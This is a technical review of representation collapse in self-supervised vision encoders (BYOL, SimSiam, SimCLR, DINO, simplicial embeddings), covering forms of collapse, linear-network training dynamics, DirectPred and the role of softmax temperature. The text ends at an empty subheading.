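# Representation collapse in self-supervised learning and the effect of softmax temperature

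## How self-supervised encoders are trained and what collapse means

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answer is in the data itself. The most important part of the network is the encoder, which turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation. The representation is then used for other tasks, such as classification. Representation collapse is a failure of self-supervised learning in which the network gives the same or nearly the same output for different inputs.

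Joint-embedding methods, a large family of self-supervised methods, train an encoder to produce matching outputs for two randomly altered copies of an input, called views. An encoder that gives the same output for every input solves this task perfectly. Researchers who study collapse want to know why training usually avoids this solution, how much variety the representations lose even so, and how to detect the reduction. The outcome depends partly on the softmax temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens a network's output.

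### One photograph, two views

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, the usual example of a non-contrastive method. Such methods match two views of an input without pushing different inputs apart. Given a photograph of a dog, BYOL picks two random patches, resizes each to 224 by 224 pixels, and randomly flips, recolours and blurs them. One view might show the dog's head in grey, and the other its hind legs with an orange tint.

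One view goes into the online network, or student. Its encoder, a standard image network called ResNet-50, produces a representation of 2,048 numbers. A projector, a small network with one hidden layer, reduces these to 256 numbers, and a predictor of the same design turns those into another 256. The other view goes into the target network, or teacher, which has an encoder and a projector but no predictor. The predictor's output for one view is trained to match the teacher's projection of the other.

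Gradient descent, which shifts a network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, changes only the student. BYOL applies a stop-gradient to the teacher's output, meaning that the update treats this output as a constant. The teacher's weights $\xi$ instead trail the student's weights $\theta$ as a slow moving average,

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta,$$

where $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. (Grill and colleagues write this rate as τ, a letter that other papers use for the softmax temperature.) Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, dropped the moving average. In their method, SimSiam, both branches share one set of weights, and only the predictor and the stop-gradient distinguish student from teacher.

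After training, BYOL keeps only the student's encoder. Researchers then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its representations of labelled images. They use the probe's accuracy on held-out images to measure the quality of the representations. BYOL with a ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, so guessing gives 0.1%. The probe is trained on the encoder's output, whereas the loss is computed after the projector and predictor, so a probe can score above chance even when the projector has collapsed.

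An experiment by Grill and colleagues explains why the teacher is updated during training. They gave the teacher fixed random weights, so its output could not collapse. A student trained to match it scored 18.8% on the linear probe, although the random network itself scored only 1.4%. If matching a poor target yields a better network, that network can serve as the next target, and so on. But a target that depends on the student can also collapse along with it.

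### The BYOL loss and its trivial solution

BYOL scales the predictor's output $p$ and the teacher's projection $z'$ to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them. For vectors of length 1, this equals 2 minus twice their dot product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \frac{p}{\|p\|} - \frac{z'}{\|z'\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cdot\frac{\langle p, z'\rangle}{\|p\|\,\|z'\|}.$$

The last fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss ranges from 0 to 4. BYOL also swaps the two views, computes the loss again and adds it to the first.

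Suppose the student's encoder outputs the same vector for every view. Its projector then also outputs a fixed vector, $z_0$. Because the teacher's weights trail the student's, the teacher's projection also settles on a fixed vector, $c$. The predictor only has to turn $z_0$ into a vector in the same direction as $c$, and a constant offset in its last layer is enough for that. The cosine similarity is then 1 for every photograph and every pair of views, and the loss is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible loss, even though the encoder has learned nothing.

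The loss formula does not rule out collapse. BYOL and SimSiam usually avoid it because of how their weights change during training. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) found in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* that both the predictor and the stop-gradient are essential for this.

A low loss is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has learned anything. Poor probe accuracy does not prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can also score at chance, as Chen and He point out. To check for collapse, they scaled each output to length 1 and computed the standard deviation of every coordinate across images. This standard deviation is 0 under collapse and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ when the outputs are scattered evenly over the sphere, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

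### How contrastive methods differ

Contrastive methods change the task so that a constant output no longer solves it. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), a batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views. The loss for a view is low only if its output lies much closer to that of its partner from the same photograph than to those of the other $2(N-1)$ views, the negatives. A constant encoder makes all these similarities equal, so the loss is $\ln(2N-1)$, about 9 for a batch of 4,096, which is no better than guessing the partner at random. Contrastive methods tend to need large batches or a stored queue of past outputs to supply the negatives.

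### Softmax and its temperature

Softmax turns a list of $K$ scores into $K$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The number τ is the temperature. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the output at τ = 1 is roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). At τ = 0.1 the output is nearly one-hot, because the leading coordinate is more than 0.9999. At τ = 10 the output is (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), close to uniform.

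Methods apply the softmax to different scores, so the effect of the temperature also differs. In SimCLR, the scores are similarities between one view and all the others in the batch, so the softmax runs over samples. DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, applies a softmax to the $K$ output coordinates of a single view. It uses separate temperatures for the student and teacher and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's distribution. Lavoie, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification*, place the softmax between the encoder and the projector. They pass the encoder's output through a linear layer, split the result into $L$ groups of $V$ numbers and apply a softmax to each group, which gives a simplicial embedding (SEM).

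### Covariance, rank, entropy and divergence

The covariance matrix of $N$ representations has one row and one column for each coordinate. Its entry for coordinates $a$ and $b$ is

$$C_{ab} = \mathbb{E}\big[(z_a-m_a)(z_b-m_b)\big],$$

where $z_a$ is coordinate $a$ of a representation, $m_a$ is the mean of that coordinate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all $N$ representations.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how strongly two coordinates vary together. The sum of the diagonal is the total variance, which is the average squared distance of a representation from the mean representation.

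Singular values measure the same scatter along separate directions. After subtracting their mean, the representations form the rows of a matrix whose singular values measure how far they spread along a set of perpendicular directions, from widest to narrowest. Each singular value, squared and divided by $N$, is the variance along its direction. The matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of these directions in which the representations vary.

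The entropy of a softmax output $p$ with $K$ entries, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is 0 when the output is one-hot and $\ln K$ when it is uniform. The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$, $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, measures how poorly $p$ approximates $q$ and is 0 only when they are equal. DINO's loss, the cross-entropy, is the entropy of the teacher's output plus the KL divergence of the teacher's output from the student's.

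### Four forms of collapse

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) defines collapse broadly, as a state in which distinct inputs become indistinguishable. In practice the word covers several conditions. The table shows them for four photographs, each with a two-coordinate representation and a four-coordinate softmax output. The last row is a healthy case for comparison.

| Case | Vector shown | Dog | Bus | Rose | Cup | Total variance |
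|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | representation | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Dimensional collapse | representation | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 5 |
| Uniform collapse | softmax output | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0 |
| One-hot collapse | softmax output | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| One-hot, no collapse | softmax output | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.75 |

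In complete collapse, every input gets the same representation. In dimensional collapse, the representations differ, but only along a few of the available directions. The four representations in the table all lie on one line, so their rank is 1 out of a possible 2. Their total variance is still large, so total variance alone cannot detect dimensional collapse.

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, produced both kinds of collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained an encoder and projector, without a predictor, to minimise the squared distance between two views of each image. When the projector had two outputs, every image landed on a single point. When they rescaled each coordinate to a fixed variance, the points spread out along a line. The points filled the plane only when they also removed the correlation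 between the coordinates. With 128 outputs, linear probe accuracy was 35.4% with neither change, 70.9% with fixed variance and 84.4% with both. The final training loss rose in the same order, from 0.00 to 7.01 to 39.04.

Contrastive training does not prevent dimensional collapse. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional projections. According to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), about 30 of the singular values had dropped to zero, which means the projections did not vary along about 30 directions.

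In practice, a representation's variance is rarely exactly zero in any direction, so any definition of dimensional collapse needs a cut-off. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a representation as dimensionally collapsed when all but $r$ eigenvalues of its covariance matrix (the variances along its separate directions) are at most some small ε, where $r$ is smaller than both the number of dimensions and the number of samples. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) treats collapse as a matter of degree. In SimSiam encoders trained on 5% of ImageNet or more, roughly the last 80 singular values fell to zero, and a few hundred more shrank as the training set grew. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term "soft collapse" for representations that technically have full rank but keep nearly all their variation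 in a few directions. Researchers detect this with an effective rank, a smooth measure that is lowest when only one singular value is nonzero and highest when all are equal.

Uniform collapse and one-hot collapse concern softmax outputs. Caron and colleagues describe both for DINO, where the output becomes either flat or dominated by one coordinate, whatever the input. In both cases the KL part of the loss is 0 because student and teacher agree, but the entropy part is $\ln K$ when the output is uniform and 0 when it is one-hot. Names vary between papers. *Panda* (2025), which applies self-distillation to particle-physics data, calls the one-hot case "single-prototype collapse". *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) calls it "dimensional collapse" and the uniform case "informational collapse". Depending on the paper, "dimensional collapse" can therefore mean that representations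 span too few directions or that one softmax coordinate dominates.

*On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (Govindarajan, Sidén et al., 2024) explains one-hot and uniform softmax collapse through clustering. Each of the $K$ coordinates has a reference vector, or prototype, and the score measures how close a representation lies to it. A healthy model needs distinct prototypes and inputs spread over all of them. In one-hot collapse, all inputs are assigned to the same prototype. In uniform collapse, the output is flat because every prototype is equally far from every input, which in practice happens when the prototypes have merged into one vector.

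### A one-hot output is not a collapse

Every output in the last two rows of the table has entropy 0, so the sharpness of individual outputs cannot distinguish a collapsed model from one that sorts its inputs into clean groups. The two models differ in whether different inputs get different one-hot vectors. This difference shows up in the entropy of the average output, which is 0 in the collapsed row and $\ln 4$ in the healthy one.

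SEM is a larger-scale example. When Lavoie and colleagues trained BYOL with a softmax temperature of 0.01 on the encoder output, the groups were close to one-hot. SEM uses 5,000 groups of 13 numbers by default, so even if every group were exactly one-hot, there would still be $13^{5000}$ possible representations.

Total variance puts a number on the distinction. Let $p$ be the softmax output for an input and $\bar p$ the average output over all inputs. Then

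$$\text{total variance} = \mathbb{E}\,\|p\|^2 - \|\bar p\|^2 \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The entries of $p$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when $p$ is one-hot. The entries of the average output also add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at $1/K$, when they are all equal. Reaching the maximum of $1 - 1/K$ therefore requires one-hot outputs and equal use of all $K$ vectors. For $K = 4$, this maximum is the 0.75 in the table. With $L$ groups, as in SEM, the maximum is $L(1 - 1/V)$.

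If every output is one-hot and a share $w_k$ of the inputs gets vector $k$, the total variance is $1 - \sum_k w_k^2$, which is the chance that two inputs drawn at random get different vectors. If the dog and the bus shared one vector and the rose and the cup shared another, the variance would be 0.5. If all inputs share one vector, the variance is 0, even though each output is still one-hot. A low temperature can therefore occur with the highest possible variance or with none.

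The average output can look nearly uniform even when the inputs fall into far fewer groups than there are prototypes, because softmax splits its mass equally among identical prototypes. Govindarajan and colleagues found that in one trained DINO-family model with 65,536 prototypes, only 1,157 differed noticeably from one another. If each prototype had $r$ copies, the total variance of the output could not exceed $1/r - 1/K$.

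Representations can lose variety without meeting any of these definitions. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports representations of graph data that vary widely over the whole dataset and occupy many dimensions but are constant within each hidden category of input. Such representations cannot support tasks that depend on differences within a category, and the training loss does not reveal the failure.

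## Theory: why BYOL-style training can avoid the constant solution

Whether BYOL ends at the constant solution depends on how its weights change during training. Tian and colleagues derived equations for these changes in a version of BYOL simple enough to solve by hand, and much of the later theory builds on their work. BYOL's loss contains no softmax, so temperature does not appear in the equations. The equations describe how the variance of the student's projected output, which is the predictor's input, changes along each direction. Collapse is dimensional if the variance is zero in some directions and complete if it is zero in all of them.

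### BYOL with linear networks

The model replaces each network with a matrix. $W$ stands for the student's encoder and projector together, $W_a$ for the teacher's, and $W_p$ for the predictor. There are no constant offsets, no nonlinear layers and no scaling to length 1. For two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one input, the loss is

$$J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\| W_p W x_1 - \mathrm{sg}(W_a x_2)\|^2,$$

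where sg marks the stop-gradient. With large batches and small steps, training follows three differential equations, in which a dot means a rate of change:

$$\dot W = W_p^{\top}R - \eta W,\qquad \dot W_p = \alpha_p R\, W^{\top} - \eta W_p,\qquad \dot W_a = \beta\,(W - W_a),$$

$$R = W_a X - W_p W (X + X').$$

The matrix $X$ measures how much inputs differ from one another, and $X'$ measures how much the views of a single input differ. The weight decay $\eta$ shrinks every weight towards zero. The predictor's learning rate is $\alpha_p$ times the student's, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the teacher follows the student. Without offsets, the only constant output is the zero vector, so complete collapse means $W = 0$.

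Suppose there is no predictor and the teacher equals the student. The terms in $X$ then cancel, which leaves $\dot W = -W(X' + \eta I)$, and $W$ shrinks to zero. Now suppose the predictor is present but the stop-gradient is not. Gradient descent then also adjusts the target, and the update becomes

$$\dot W = -(W_p^{\top}W_p + I)\,W X' - (W_p - I)^{\top}(W_p - I)\,W X - \eta W.$$

Without the stop-gradient, every term in the update pulls $W$ towards zero, because shrinking both outputs is an easy way to bring them closer together. The stop-gradient removes this option, so the student's update keeps the term $W_p^{\top}W_a X$, which can make $W$ grow.

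The predictor does not help the student match the teacher any better, since $W$ alone could already do that. It matters because $W$ and $W_p$ multiply each other's updates, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. Tian and colleagues also proved that

$$W W^{\top} = \alpha_p^{-1}\,W_p^{\top}W_p + e^{-2\eta t}\,C,$$

where $C$ depends only on the starting weights. The predictor therefore cannot do all the learning while the student stays useless, and weight decay gradually erases the influence of the starting weights.

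### How the predictor lines up with the representations

To solve the equations, Tian and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions:

- The teacher is always a multiple of the student, $W_a = \kappa W$. The ratio $\kappa$ is small while the student grows quickly and approaches 1 as it settles. (The paper writes this ratio as τ.)
- The data vary equally in all directions, and so do the views, so $X = I$ and $X' = \sigma^2 I$.
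- The predictor is a symmetric matrix.

The covariance matrix of the student's output is then $F = WW^{\top}$, and it evolves together with the predictor:

$$\dot W_p = -\tfrac{\alpha_p}{2}(1+\sigma^2)(W_pF + FW_p) + \alpha_p\kappa F - \eta W_p,$$

$$\dot F = -(1+\sigma^2)(W_p^2F + FW_p^2) + \kappa(W_pF + FW_p) - 2\eta F.$$

An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in which the outputs vary independently of the other directions, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. Two symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors exactly when the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference, that is, when $FW_p - W_pF = 0$. Tian and colleagues showed that this difference shrinks exponentially as long as every eigenvalue of

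$$K = (1+\sigma^2)\left(\tfrac{\alpha_p}{2}F + W_p^2\right) - \kappa W_p + \tfrac32\eta I$$

stays above some positive number. The predictor's eigenvectors then turn until they match those of $F$.

They checked this on a real network by training BYOL with a ResNet-18 encoder for 100 epochs on STL-10, a ten-class image dataset. The eigenvectors did gradually align, and the predictor became more symmetric without any constraint requiring it. Some eigenvalues of $F$ grew while others shrank towards zero, so BYOL can avoid complete collapse and still lose variation along some directions.

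### The equations for one direction

Once the eigenvectors match, each direction evolves separately. Let $s$ be the variance of the student's output along one direction and $p$ the predictor's eigenvalue there, which is the factor by which the predictor stretches the output. Then

$$\dot p = \alpha_p s\,[\kappa - (1+\sigma^2)p] - \eta p,\qquad \dot s = 2ps\,[\kappa - (1+\sigma^2)p] - 2\eta s.$$

The variance grows while $p$ is small enough for the bracketed term to outweigh the weight decay, and shrinks if $p$ is too large.

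Without weight decay, there are two families of fixed points. In the collapsed family $s = 0$, and in the other $p = \kappa/(1+\sigma^2)$ and $s$ can take any value. A direction is certain to avoid collapse if it starts with $s > p^2/\alpha_p$. With weight decay, $p$ and $s$ approach the curve $s = p^2/\alpha_p$ whatever their starting values, and along that curve

$$\dot p = p^2\,[\kappa - (1+\sigma^2)p] - \eta p.$$

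For a fixed $\kappa$, this equation has a stable fixed point at $p = 0$, which is the collapsed solution. If the weight decay is below $\kappa^2/\big(4(1+\sigma^2)\big)$, it also has two others:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{\kappa \pm \sqrt{\kappa^2 - 4\eta(1+\sigma^2)}}{2(1+\sigma^2)}.$$

The larger value, $p_+$, is stable, and a direction that settles there does not collapse. A direction that starts above the smaller value, $p_-$, rises or falls to $p_+$, and one that starts below $p_-$ falls to zero.

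### Settings that make a direction vanish

The table gives the barrier and the surviving value for $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, calculated from the formula above.

| Weight decay $\eta$ | Teacher ratio $\kappa$ | Barrier $p_-$ | Surviving value $p_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.746 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.683 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.470 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | none | none: the direction vanishes |
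| 0.25 | 1 | none | none: the direction vanishes |

More weight decay raises the barrier and lowers the value at which a surviving direction settles. If weight decay $\eta$ exceeds a threshold, every direction vanishes wherever it starts. The threshold is 0.2 for $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 1$, and ordinary settings are far below it. Tian and colleagues convert a practical weight decay to $\eta$ by dividing it by the learning rate, so their STL-10 setting of 0.0004 at a learning rate of 0.03 corresponds to an $\eta$ of about 0.013. Some weight decay helps because it ties the student to the predictor. Without any, linear-probe accuracy on STL-10 fell from 74.5% to 70.6%.

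The predictor's learning rate $\alpha_p$ does not appear in the equation for $p$ on the curve, so it does not affect the threshold. It matters at the start of training, when a higher rate relaxes the condition $s > p^2/\alpha_p$ and fewer directions fall into the collapsed family. But a very high rate is harmful because the variance ends at $s = p^2/\alpha_p$, which is tiny if $\alpha_p$ is huge. Most of the learning then happens in the predictor, and the student hardly changes.

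The teacher's averaging rate affects training through $\kappa$. A slow teacher keeps $\kappa$ small for longer, which slows training, raises the barrier and can trap more directions near zero. But it also helps the eigenvectors align. At the start $p$ is small, so with $\kappa = 1$ the negative term $-\kappa W_p$ in $K$ outweighs the terms that depend on $p^2$, and alignment can fail. A slow teacher shrinks that negative term, then lets $\kappa$ rise as the student settles. Tian and colleagues describe this as an automatic curriculum, in which the predictor's goal starts easy and becomes harder.

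Forcing the predictor to be symmetric, as the theory assumes, allows a test of these predictions. BYOL with a symmetric linear predictor reached 75.1% accuracy on STL-10 with a moving-average teacher, but only 36.6% without the moving average. Applying weight decay to the predictor but not to the rest of the network brought accuracy without the moving average back to 71.1%, and a faster-learning predictor also helped, as the theory predicts. An ordinary linear predictor, which need not be symmetric, lost much less without the moving average, falling from 74.5% to 72.9%. The need for a slow teacher therefore comes partly from the symmetry constraint.

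The assumption of equal variation in all directions is less restrictive. In an appendix, Tian and colleagues let the strength of the noise in the views vary by direction. The learned output then keeps the directions that the noise barely affects and weakens those that it disturbs. Without a predictor, only directions completely unaffected by the noise could survive.

### DirectPred

If the theory is right, there is no need to train the predictor. DirectPred, which Tian and colleagues designed as a test of this idea, estimates $F$ from a moving average over batches, computes its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and builds a predictor with the same eigenvectors and with eigenvalues

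$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon \max_i s_i.$$

The square root comes from the curve $s = p^2/\alpha_p$. The small extra term lifts the weakest directions so that they learn faster. Gradient descent trains only the student.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy after 300 epochs, compared with 69.9% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent and 72.5% for BYOL's standard two-layer predictor. After 60 epochs, the accuracies were 64.4%, 59.4% and 64.7%, respectively. On STL-10 after 100 epochs, DirectPred reached 77.9%, the trained linear predictor 74.5% and the two-layer predictor 78.9%.

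Two further experiments on STL-10 support the proposed mechanism. Tian and colleagues subtracted a constant from each $s_j$ before taking the square root, which set the predictor's eigenvalue to exactly zero in the weak directions. With a constant of 0.1, accuracy fell to 46.6% and varied widely between runs, as expected if those directions stay trapped at zero. They also tested another explanation, from the BYOL and SimSiam papers, that the predictor works because it is always close to the best predictor of the teacher's output. When they calculated the best linear predictor and used it directly, accuracy stayed between 32% and 41%.

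DirectPred's success shows that a predictor with the properties the theory describes is enough to train a good encoder, but it does not prove that BYOL's nonlinear predictor works the same way. Tian and colleagues offer only the intuition that a wide two-layer predictor starts with many random directions, some of which happen to align quickly.

### Removing the extra assumptions

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, kept the linear networks but dropped the assumptions about the data, the predictor's symmetry and the teacher's proportionality. They first considered plain gradient descent on the original loss, with neither stop-gradient nor moving average. If $A$ is the encoder, $B$ the predictor, $\lambda$ the weight decay, and $x$ and $y$ two views, then

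$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|A\|^2 = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|BAx - Ay\|^2 - \lambda\|A\|^2 \;\le\; -\lambda\|A\|^2.$$

The encoder's weights therefore shrink to zero at least exponentially fast, whatever the data. The proof requires weight decay ($\lambda > 0$). If $\lambda = 0$, the same equation shows only that the weights shrink while the prediction error is nonzero.

With a stop-gradient or a moving average, and small enough weight decay, non-collapsed equilibria exist "in general", meaning for any data distribution after an arbitrarily small adjustment. These equilibria are also, in general, asymptotically stable, so a run that starts close enough to one converges to it.

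For inputs that are single numbers, the result can be compared directly with the earlier theory. Let $\rho$ be the mean of $x^2$ and $c$ the mean of $xy$. Non-collapsed equilibria exist exactly when $c^2 \ge 4\rho\lambda$. Under the assumptions of Tian and colleagues, $\rho = 1+\sigma^2$ and $c = 1$, so the condition becomes $\lambda \le 1/\big(4(1+\sigma^2)\big)$, which is their threshold for a settled teacher. The barrier and the surviving value also reappear as the radii of two spheres on which the encoder's weights can come to rest. Only the outer sphere is stable.

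The stability of the outer sphere does not guarantee that training reaches it, because the zero solution is also stable. Ponce and colleagues could not prove that training converges. They ran 10,000 simulations with single-number inputs and random settings. The share of runs that ended on the outer sphere was 92.8% with the moving average and 82.0% with the stop-gradient alone. The remaining runs collapsed to zero.

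They also proved a conjecture from the original BYOL paper, that although each BYOL update uses a gradient, the updates are not, in general, gradient descent on any one smooth function. This holds for nonlinear networks too, under mild conditions. The loss therefore need not fall steadily during training.

Ponce and colleagues trained a reduced version of V-JEPA, a model that learns from video by predicting representations, for 300,000 steps. The weights were still changing at the end, both with the stop-gradient alone and with the moving average. Action-recognition accuracy rose at first in both cases, then fell with the stop-gradient alone and levelled off with the moving average. Real training runs may therefore stop long before they reach an equilibrium, so results about equilibria describe at most where a run is heading.

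### The cosine loss and implicit variance regularization

BYOL and SimSiam use the cosine similarity, whereas the analyses above use the squared distance. Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, compared the two in linear networks whose predictor DirectPred sets. Let $\lambda_m$ now be the predictor's eigenvalue in direction $m$, which rises and falls with the variance there, and $\hat z_m$ the output along that direction. For the squared distance, averaged over views,

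$$\dot{\hat z}_m \propto \lambda_m(1-\lambda_m)\,\hat z_m.$$

Outputs grow when the eigenvalue is below 1 and shrink when it is above 1, so the eigenvalue in each direction settles at 1 on its own. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' equation when $\kappa = 1$ and there is no weight decay or variation between views.

For the cosine loss, the directions depend on each other, because scaling the output to length 1 means that one direction can gain only at the expense of others. Whether direction $m$ grows or shrinks depends on the sign of

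$$\sum_{k\neq m}\lambda_k(\lambda_k-\lambda_m).$$

If two directions have eigenvalues 3 and 1, the sum is $1\times(1-3) = -2$ for the stronger one, which shrinks, and $3\times(3-1) = 6$ for the weaker one, which grows. Training stops changing the eigenvalues when all the nonzero ones are equal, whatever their common value. Halvagal and colleagues call both effects implicit variance regularization. The updates restore variance even though the loss has no term that rewards it.

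This protection weakens as a direction's variance shrinks, because in both cases the update for a direction is multiplied by its own $\lambda_m$. A direction with little variance therefore recovers slowly, and one with none does not recover at all. Halvagal and colleagues designed a modified loss, IsoLoss, to remove this factor. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 encoder, DirectPred reached 92.0% with a moving-average teacher but only 12.1% without one. IsoLoss reached 91.5% both with and without the moving average, slightly below BYOL's 92.6%. On the harder CIFAR-100, removing the moving average lowered IsoLoss's accuracy by almost five points. These results support the view that one function of a slow teacher is to help low-variance directions grow.

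The choice of loss also changes what happens when the stop-gradient or the predictor is removed. Without the stop-gradient, the eigenvalues fall to zero under the squared distance but grow without limit under the cosine loss. Without the predictor, the network does not learn under the squared distance and learns too slowly to be useful under the cosine loss. Simulations of small linear networks matched all four predictions.

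The theory matches larger networks less closely. In a ResNet-18 trained with DirectPred and the squared distance, the eigenvalues settled near 1 as predicted. With BYOL's nonlinear predictor and the same loss, the eigenvalues stayed spread over a wide range. BYOL followed the theory more closely under the cosine loss, and its eigenvalues rose one after another in steps.

### Inputs that cannot all be fitted

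*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, by Yao, Li and Liu, removes the network and applies gradient descent directly to the representations. The task is classification, and each example has a trainable vector $u$ and each class a trainable vector $v_i$. The loss is the squared distance between each example's vector and the vector of its class. If each class is a single photograph and its examples are altered copies of it, the task becomes matching views.

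If every example belongs clearly to one class, the classes do not interact. Each class vector settles near the average starting position of its examples, and different classes stay apart. The outcome changes when a fraction $r$ of the examples has to match all classes at once. Such examples stand for mislabelled or ambiguous data, or for inputs that the network cannot tell apart. They settle at the average $\bar v$ of all class vectors and pull every class towards it. At rest,

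$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v,$$

which is possible for $r > 0$ only if every $v_i$ equals $\bar v$. All classes end at the same point.

This collapse is slow when few examples conflict. Ordinary examples reach their class at a rate $\gamma$, set by the learning rate, and the classes merge at a rate of about $\gamma r$. If 5% of the examples conflict, merging is about twenty times slower than fitting, so training looks successful at first and then deteriorates. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the smallest distance between two class vectors kept shrinking and the loss kept falling.

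They then added a shared linear projection $W$, which acts on both the example vectors and the class vectors, and a stop-gradient on whichever side is the target. The condition at rest becomes

$$W^2 v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v.$$

Along eigenvectors of $W^2$ with eigenvalue 1, the class vectors must again equal their average. Along those with eigenvalue $1-r$, the average must be zero but the classes may differ. The projection can thus confine the conflict to some directions and leave others free to separate the classes. Without the stop-gradient, classes could differ only if another matrix built from $W$ had an eigenvalue of $1/(1-r)$. This value is above 1, and the matrix's eigenvalues cannot exceed 1, so all classes merge even with the projection.

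In simulations with the stop-gradient, the eigenvalues of $W^2$ clustered near 1 and $1-r$, with some near 0. On MNIST, a linear projection with a stop-gradient kept accuracy high and class vectors apart for 200 epochs, although this was a single run. Another experiment used a linear encoder on artificial data with two classes, where a fraction $r$ of the examples in each class had the wrong features. With the stop-gradient, the class vectors stayed apart and accuracy came close to $1-r$, the best possible on such data.

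### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify how the network maps inputs to outputs. A real network can output a nonzero constant through its bias terms, whereas a linear network without them can collapse only to zero. The models also leave out normalization layers and the noise from small batches. Yao and colleagues point out that this noise could push a single run into collapse even if the average run avoids it. Their model also lets each example's representation move freely, so each class shrinks to a point, whereas real classes remain spread out. They therefore do not consider it suited to studying accuracy. None of the models describes the encoder's output separately from the projector's, although a linear probe uses the encoder's output. Experiments are needed to show how far the conclusions apply to real networks.

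Despite their different equations, the accounts give similar explanations for why collapse occurs under the squared distance without a stop-gradient. Gradient descent can always reduce any remaining error by moving the targets closer together. In the linear models, the error comes from differences between views or from an imperfect predictor, and weight decay adds to the shrinkage. In the model of Yao and colleagues, the error comes from conflicting examples. When they replaced the free vectors with a linear encoder, the class vectors moved closer together even without conflicting examples, because the encoder could not fit the data exactly.

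Accounts differ on how the predictor prevents collapse. Tian and colleagues argue that it creates non-collapsed equilibria by changing how the weights grow. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one view's representation reveals about the other's. A standard lower bound on it has a term that rewards agreement between matching views and a marginal term that penalizes agreement between views paired at random. The researchers argue that SimSiam lacks the marginal term and that the predictor stands in for it. When they removed SimSiam's predictor and added the marginal term, training did not collapse, and linear-probe accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary SimSiam. Training therefore needs some force against collapse, but not necessarily a predictor. The experiment does not show that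 the predictor in ordinary SimSiam approximates this term, since any effective force against collapse could have the same result.

*Drive vs. Decay* extends the analysis to joint-embedding predictive architectures, the family that includes V-JEPA. Its theory compares a driving force, which depends on how the views are made and how well the predictor and target align, with a decay force, which depends on the predictor's capacity and the covariance of the data. The model learns when the ratio of drive to decay is above 1 and collapses when it is below 1. In this theory the predictor's capacity contributes to collapse, whereas Tian and colleagues suggested that a wider predictor helps directions align. To prevent collapse, the paper proposes biasing a transformer predictor towards the identity, so that it initially passes its input through almost unchanged.

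## Theory: how a low softmax temperature shrinks the spread of outputs

BYOL has no softmax, but SEM can add one after the encoder. This softmax acts separately on each of $L$ groups of $V$ scores at temperature τ. Spread here means the distance between the softmax outputs of two inputs. Within a group, a low temperature shrinks this distance almost to zero when the same score is largest for both inputs, and can increase it when different scores are largest.

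### Thirteen scores, one slightly ahead

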